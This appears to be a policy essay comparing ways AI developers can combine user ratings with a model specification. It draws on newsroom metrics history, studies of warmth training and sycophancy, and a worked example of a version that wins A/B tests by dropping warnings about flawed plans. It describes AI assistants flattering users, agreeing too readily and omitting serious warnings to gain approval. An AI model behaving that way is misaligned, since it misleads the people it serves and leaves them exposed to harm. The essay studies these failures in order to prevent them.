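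*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a developer follows its own specification. Behavioral evidence comes from observing what models do, and process evidence comes from learning how the company works. Some evidence of each kind is public, but there are significant gaps.

OpenAI tested how well six of its models follow the Model Spec, using scenarios that cover as much of the document as possible. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 80% for o3 and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly lower, at 87%, and the faster "Instant" models scored 82% and 84%. Part of the rise from GPT-4o comes from judging older models by rules OpenAI wrote after training them, but the company believes that most of it reflects real improvement. The test uses only a few examples for each rule, so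 a score of 87% doesn't mean that 13% of ordinary conversations break a rule. It also combines many rules into one figure, so a model could score well overall while still flattering people.

Evidence of how a company makes these decisions mostly depends on what it chooses to disclose. OpenAI's release notes contain a few useful cases. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update meant to improve the length of answers less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. This shows that OpenAI will sometimes reverse a release on evidence other than users' ratings, at least when automated monitoring detects a problem.

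Users' preferences can also change a product without any change to the Model Spec. In January 2026 OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on its lighter settings after observing that people preferred faster answers. It made a further small cut in February and described both as part of a search for the best balance between speed and quality. This is a defensible use of user feedback, since people know how long they are willing to wait and could choose a slower setting, but they are less able to notice an error that a few more seconds of thinking would have caught. OpenAI did not report how much the change reduced accuracy. In January it also mistakenly reduced thinking time on a longer setting, Extended, which it did not restore until February 4.

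Outsiders can't discover most such decisions by talking to a model. One developer could keep thumbs ratings out of training, another could include them and correct the results, and both could produce equally candid assistants. Changes to the rules are easier to follow, because anyone can compare two editions of the Model Spec. When training produces behavior that conflicts with the document, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the text. If OpenAI decided that users were right to want more agreement, readers would be able to see the change in a rewritten rule. But OpenAI could also double the weight on thumbs ratings without changing the Model Spec.

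## Ways of combining the two, compared

Even a developer with a detailed specification has to decide how much users' reactions should count when it trains a model or chooses a version to release. Newsrooms faced the same question about reader traffic, and most of the options available to AI developers have a newsroom precedent. Four differences between a newspaper and an AI company affect how useful those precedents are.

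### How far the newsroom comparison holds

Traffic data could change the news only if someone looked at it and acted on it. Petre concludes in *Data-Driven Editorial?* that nobody can tell how a tool such as Chartbeat affects journalism without examining how a particular newsroom uses it. Training leaves much less room for interpretation, because a reward based on thumbs ratings changes the model whatever the staff think a thumbs-up means. Christin's contrast between New York and Paris therefore has little bearing on training. The experiments that paid journalists per click are more relevant, since a training reward works like a bonus, except that it can't be declined.

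Interpretation matters again when staff set the weights and read A/B test results. Editors at the *Times* often used traffic figures to support decisions they had already made, and a product team eager to launch can use a favorable test the same way.

A front page is also public. In August 2013 the satirical site *The Onion* ran a spoof article in the name of CNN's digital editor, explaining that a story about the singer Miley Cyrus was leading CNN's home page purely to drive up traffic. The joke worked because everyone could see the page. Chats are private, so developers can't count on rivals and readers to notice when they chase approval. Personalization makes chats even harder to compare, because two people who ask the same question have less reason to expect the same answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, the default model that OpenAI introduced in May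 2026 can draw on past chats, uploaded files and a connected Gmail account, at first for some paying users.

But privacy also weakens one argument for overruling users. An editor who led with celebrity gossip displaced a story that every reader might have needed. If one person wants a cheerful assistant, nobody else has to have one. Users therefore have a stronger claim to decide an assistant's tone than readers had to decide what went on the front page.

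Journalists also shared professional standards that didn't come from their employer, which is partly why the staff of LaPlace jointly refused numerical targets and Deadspin's staff quit within a week. Expert testers have no comparable tradition of how an assistant should deliver bad news, and they work largely from a specification that the company can rewrite. Resistance in newsrooms is therefore a poor guide to what AI staff will do, and limits that a company has published in advance matter more. Collective resignation was a weak safeguard even for journalists, since Deadspin still ended up promoting casinos.

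Finally, Gawker made its money differently from an AI company that sells subscriptions. Gawker sold advertising, so every visitor was worth something, while an extra chat with a subscriber brings an AI company no revenue and adds to its computing costs. Gawker's experience is therefore less relevant to a company that relies on subscriptions, and Yan and Miller's finding that polarizing articles held readers' attention without winning subscribers is more relevant. An AI company that sold advertising or charged by use would be more like Gawker.

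Some of Petre's advice to newsrooms applies despite these differences. She recommends that they decide what metrics are for away from daily deadlines, and warns that a prominent ranking can displace other ways of judging work even if nobody intended it to. A company that ranks candidate models by a single score at a launch meeting runs the same risk.

### A version that challenges fewer plans

Suppose a developer has to choose between version A, its current assistant, and version B, which challenges users' plans less often. In an A/B test, users give a thumbs-up to 55% of A's answers and 60% of B's. Of every 1,000 plans users bring, 200 have a serious flaw and 800 are sound. A challenges 500 of the 1,000, and B challenges 300. This could have happened in two quite different ways.

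| Per 1,000 plans | A | B, if it dropped quibbles | B, if it dropped warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws raised, out of 200 | 180 | 170 | 100 |
| Sound plans challenged, out of 800 | 320 | 130 | 200 |
| All challenges | 500 | 300 | 300 |

Users are right to prefer B if it dropped quibbles, but if it dropped warnings, 80 more people in every 1,000 go ahead with a seriously flawed plan without hearing about the flaw. The A/B test could give the same result in both cases, because people who never receive a warning don't know they missed one.

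### A weighted sum

The simplest method is to add the two signals, as in the reward formula m + w·u. Gawker's bonuses worked this way, and its writers focused on traffic because the bonus for talking with readers was much smaller.

OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new reward signals, and each addition changes how much the others count. Training on a sum of signals can also neglect qualities that the sum leaves out. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a reward for empathy, plus terms for length and general quality. The model became more empathetic, but its honesty and factual recall got worse. This was a single training run, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

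To apply a weighted sum to the worked case, suppose the developer's main signal gives one point for each serious flaw raised and subtracts a quarter point for each sound plan challenged. A scores 180 − 80 = 100. B scores 137.5 if it dropped quibbles and 50 if it dropped warnings. B also earns 50 more thumbs-up per 1,000 plans, each worth w points. B therefore has the higher total at any positive w if it dropped quibbles, but only when w is above 1 if it dropped warnings.

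If a thumbs-up has a weight of 1, it counts for as much as warning someone about a serious flaw. Few developers would defend that exchange rate if they saw it written down, but every weighted sum sets one. A weighted sum fails when nobody has worked out the rate, or when the main signal is poor at recognizing serious flaws.

### The specification as a limit

A developer can instead set limits that user approval cannot override, then choose among the versions within those limits based on user signals. Similarly, Gawker banned a few kinds of post even on days when a writer's only job was to attract traffic, and *The Times* of London kept its campaigns no matter how few people read them.

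The root-level rules in OpenAI's Model Spec set limits of this kind on a model's behavior. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, applies a similar limit in training. *Position*, the 2026 paper on designing language models for well-being, proposes explicit bounds on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation, so that training cannot raise approval by exceeding those bounds.

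In the worked case, the developer might require a version to point out at least 80% of serious flaws. Version A points out 90%. If version B dropped quibbles, it points out 85%, so it passes and wins on user approval. If B dropped warnings, it points out 50% and fails, however much users like it. The developer no longer has to decide how much user approval a warning is worth, but it still has to measure the share of serious flaws each version points out.

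Successive versions can also drift down toward the limit. If users always prefer fewer challenges, the next version might raise 82% of serious flaws and the one after that 80%, and each would meet the limit and win its A/B test. A developer should therefore set the limit at a rate it would accept permanently, and compare new versions with one from a year ago as well as with the current one. It should also count a flaw as raised only if the response gives it more than a passing mention.

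### Users decide style, developers decide substance

Journalists at *The New York Times* let data influence a story's form but not its subject. Similarly, an AI developer could use ratings to choose an assistant's tone while staff decide what it should say. This would give users control over something they know well, provided that changing the tone doesn't change the content.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and asked GPT-4o to make the assistant's answers warmer without changing their meaning or facts, then trained five models on the rewritten answers. Across four tests of factual and medical knowledge and resistance to falsehoods, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original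 models'. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

General ability hardly changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks would have missed the problem. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. Those versions did about as well as the original models or better, which suggests that warmth itself caused the errors.

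Shi and colleagues challenge that conclusion. They built a larger set of nearly 16,000 conversations and added a control model trained on ChatGPT's original answers, with no change of tone. The control model often lost as much accuracy as the warm model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests Ibrahim and colleagues also used, TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

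| Test and model | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |

On TruthfulQA, warmth did no extra harm. On TriviaQA, it lowered two of the models' scores by a further four points, while the third model did much better after training on the warm answers than on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to training on chat data that differs from the tests. But their control doesn't fully account for the earlier study's results, because the cold models in that study trained on the same kind of chats and did not get worse. The warm answers were also rewritten and the originals were not, so the two sets may differ in more than tone. All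 three models were small. Together, the studies show that training for warmth can damage accuracy, and that the amount of damage depends heavily on the data and the model.

Another way to test the separation is to score tone and substance separately. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over five messages. A language model judged whether each model gave in or flattered the user, and whether it ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings. The researchers then changed the models' instructions. Here are the failure rates for two of the models, in percent.

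| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2 | At most 0.9 |

Telling the models to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic, but also colder. Instructions that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth kept most of the improvement without the coldness. The researchers had adjusted these instructions by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so the results are probably optimistic. Still, they show that a model can become both warmer and less sycophantic if someone measures both. A developer that improves tone and assumes the substance won't change may not notice if it does.

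OpenAI made a change of this kind in August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model began to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that internal tests found no increase in flattery. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that OpenAI did not explain how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. The objection has some force, because "great start" is an assessment of the user's work as well as a friendly phrase, and it is false if the start was poor.

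OpenAI's own samples, though short, show how hard it is to change an assistant's tone without also changing its advice. *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes settings that change the assistant's "vibe" but not its capabilities, and gives sample advice for a job interview. The warmer version opens with "You've got this", although the model has no information about the person's chances. It also omits two tips from the neutral version, to research the company and to confirm the logistics.

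In the worked case, whether to mention a flaw is a matter of substance, so the developer would disregard users' preference for fewer challenges. It would keep A's policy on what to raise and use ratings to find a kinder way to say it. That is the right result if B dropped warnings. But users can be right about substance too, and if B dropped quibbles, the developer would be ignoring good evidence that A raises needless objections to sound plans.

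### A veto for expert testers

A developer can use user signals to choose a candidate version and let expert testers veto it. The editor at *The Sun* wanted a person to step in when software ranked Katy Perry above a new pope. A veto suits this kind of problem, where a usually helpful measure occasionally gives a result that any competent person can see is wrong.

The faults in a language model are rarely so obvious. OpenAI's testers could say only that the flattering GPT-4o update felt slightly off. Interconnects adds that odd models are common during development, and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is either good or bad. If testers often feel uneasy, a binding veto would block many good versions. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate versions have a serious fault, and testers object to 8 of those and to 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 23% of their objections would be correct,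 and the veto would block 27 good versions to catch 8 bad ones. Managers who saw this happen would soon start to overrule the testers, perhaps even when an objection was correct.

OpenAI has promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. That promise would be easier to keep if a tester's objection first led to a closer investigation, in which testers could describe what bothers them and others could design a test for it. That test would need to include long conversations as well as short ones, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came after the model's first reply.

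In the worked case, testers would probably block B if it dropped warnings and they happened to try enough flawed plans. They might also block it if it dropped quibbles, because people who have learned to value candor could see fewer challenges as a loss of rigor. A veto protects users from bad changes but doesn't fix existing faults. Nobody would veto A, for example, because it is already in use, even though it challenges 40% of sound plans.

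### Better signals

Developers could also keep relying on users but ask them better questions, or ask later. Newsrooms tried this when they replaced page views with reading time and built their own analytics tools.

The clearest evidence comes from Twitter, which ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replies and lingering on a tweet. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

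The algorithm's choices expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores normally vary, and researchers often call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The algorithm's choices also contained more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about that side. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political choices 0.18 lower. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent there, so engagement and stated preference conflicted on politics.

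Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they wanted had corrected one bias but not their liking for hearing that their own side is right. When tweets had the same rating, the researchers put the less hostile ones first, which greatly reduced hostility without hiding the other side. No user had asked for this rule, which came from the researchers' own judgment.

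The reordering was exploratory and drew on a small set of tweets, half of which the algorithm had already selected. The result should still worry developers who expect reflective ratings to end sycophancy, because people can still prefer agreement after they reflect.

*Position* therefore looks beyond what people say at the time. It argues that developers should offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, and suggests three kinds of signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first is a score for single answers, based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or offering support without endorsing a doubtful belief. The second comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third comes from comparing whole conversations by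 their outcomes and ranking higher those that people regret less.

The paper's example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the truth, and no rating of a single answer would penalize that.

Critics could object that measuring outcomes is noisy and invades people's privacy. *Position* answers that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that developers already optimize for measures such as retention without anyone checking how this affects people's lives. This is a persuasive case for trying the approach, but the paper doesn't report a trained model, so it doesn't show whether the signals work.

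Delayed ratings would do well in the worked case. Suppose half the people who never heard about a serious flaw regret going ahead a month later. That is 1% of A's users, and either 5% of B's if it dropped warnings or 1.5% if it dropped quibbles. With 500 replies per version, the developer would expect about 5 regrets for A, and either 25 or about 8 for B. A count of 25 would be a clear warning, but 8 is too close to 5 to matter. The method also depends on who replies. Someone whose business has failed may have canceled their subscription, and someone who never learned why it failed has nothing to report.

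### Letting each user choose

If people want different things from an assistant, the developer can let them choose. Newspapers are a weak precedent, since readers could turn to the sports section but everyone got the same front page. Twitter came closer by letting users switch from its algorithmic feed to the most recent tweets.

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users increasing choice over the chatbot's personality. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* reports that early presets included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and that GPT-5.1 added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky in November 2025. Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explained in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a single personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added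 controls for warmth and enthusiasm a month later, while some users were complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2.

These settings work well for differences of taste. They could have met some of the demand for GPT-4o's warmth without imposing it on people who found it cloying. Unlike a reward based on ratings, a setting changes the assistant only for the person who picked it.

The main objection is that people may choose flattery. One reply is that adults are entitled to it, and that knowingly asking for encouragement is different from receiving it unawares. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often called a flattering model objective, so some people who choose a friendly assistant will believe they are getting an honest one. The people who most need a challenge may also be the least likely to ask for it. Russell Brandom, a reporter at The Verge, compared traffic figures to a box of cookies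 and wanted someone else to keep the figures from him. Settings could help people like Brandom by letting them decide, while calm, how the assistant should respond when their resolve is weak. Simo acknowledged a related danger, that some people could become attached to the models.

Labels can also mislead. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* says the Cynical preset is sarcastic but also questions assumptions. A user who wants their assumptions questioned shouldn't have to accept sarcasm, and picking Friendly doesn't mean agreeing to fewer warnings. *Position* suggests choices that describe the assistant's role instead: a concierge does the task, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges them. The user could overrule the coach or leave that mode at any time.

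Settings can also interact in ways users don't expect. OpenAI says that a saved memory may override or reduce a personality's visible traits. Someone who chose Candid, but had once told ChatGPT they were easily discouraged, might get a softer assistant than they intended. People who never open the settings get the default, which the developer still has to choose.

In the worked case, the developer would offer both versions. If B dropped quibbles, an accurate label might be "raises only serious concerns", and many people would sensibly choose it. If B dropped warnings, an accurate label would be "misses half of all serious flaws". Almost nobody would choose it under that label, but many might if it were called "supportive". The developer therefore needs to know what B dropped before it can label it honestly.

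### Where the verdicts differ

| Arrangement | If B dropped quibbles | If B dropped warnings | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Release B | Release B only if w is above 1 | How well each version spots flaws, and what a thumbs-up is worth |
| Specification as a limit | Release B | Keep A | What share of serious flaws each version raises |
| Style for users, substance for staff | Keep A's challenges, reword them | Keep A's challenges, reword them | Which changes of tone leave the content intact |
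| Testers' veto | Uncertain | Keep A, if testers notice | How often testers' objections are right |
| Delayed ratings | Release B | Keep A | How people's plans turned out |
| User settings | Offer both | Label B honestly or withhold it | What B leaves out |

Most of the disagreement comes from not knowing which challenges B dropped, and the developer could find that out with little work. It could give both versions the same 1,000 plans and pick out the 200 or so that A challenged and B did not. About 5% of those plans would have a serious flaw if B dropped quibbles, and about 40% would if it dropped warnings. Someone who read 50 of them would expect to find two or three serious flaws in the first case and 20 in the second, a difference that an A/B test with a million users could miss. The reader would have to recognize a serious flaw, so the developer would need a doctor for a plan to stop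 taking a medicine and a lawyer for a plan to sign a commercial lease, rather than one of its own model designers.
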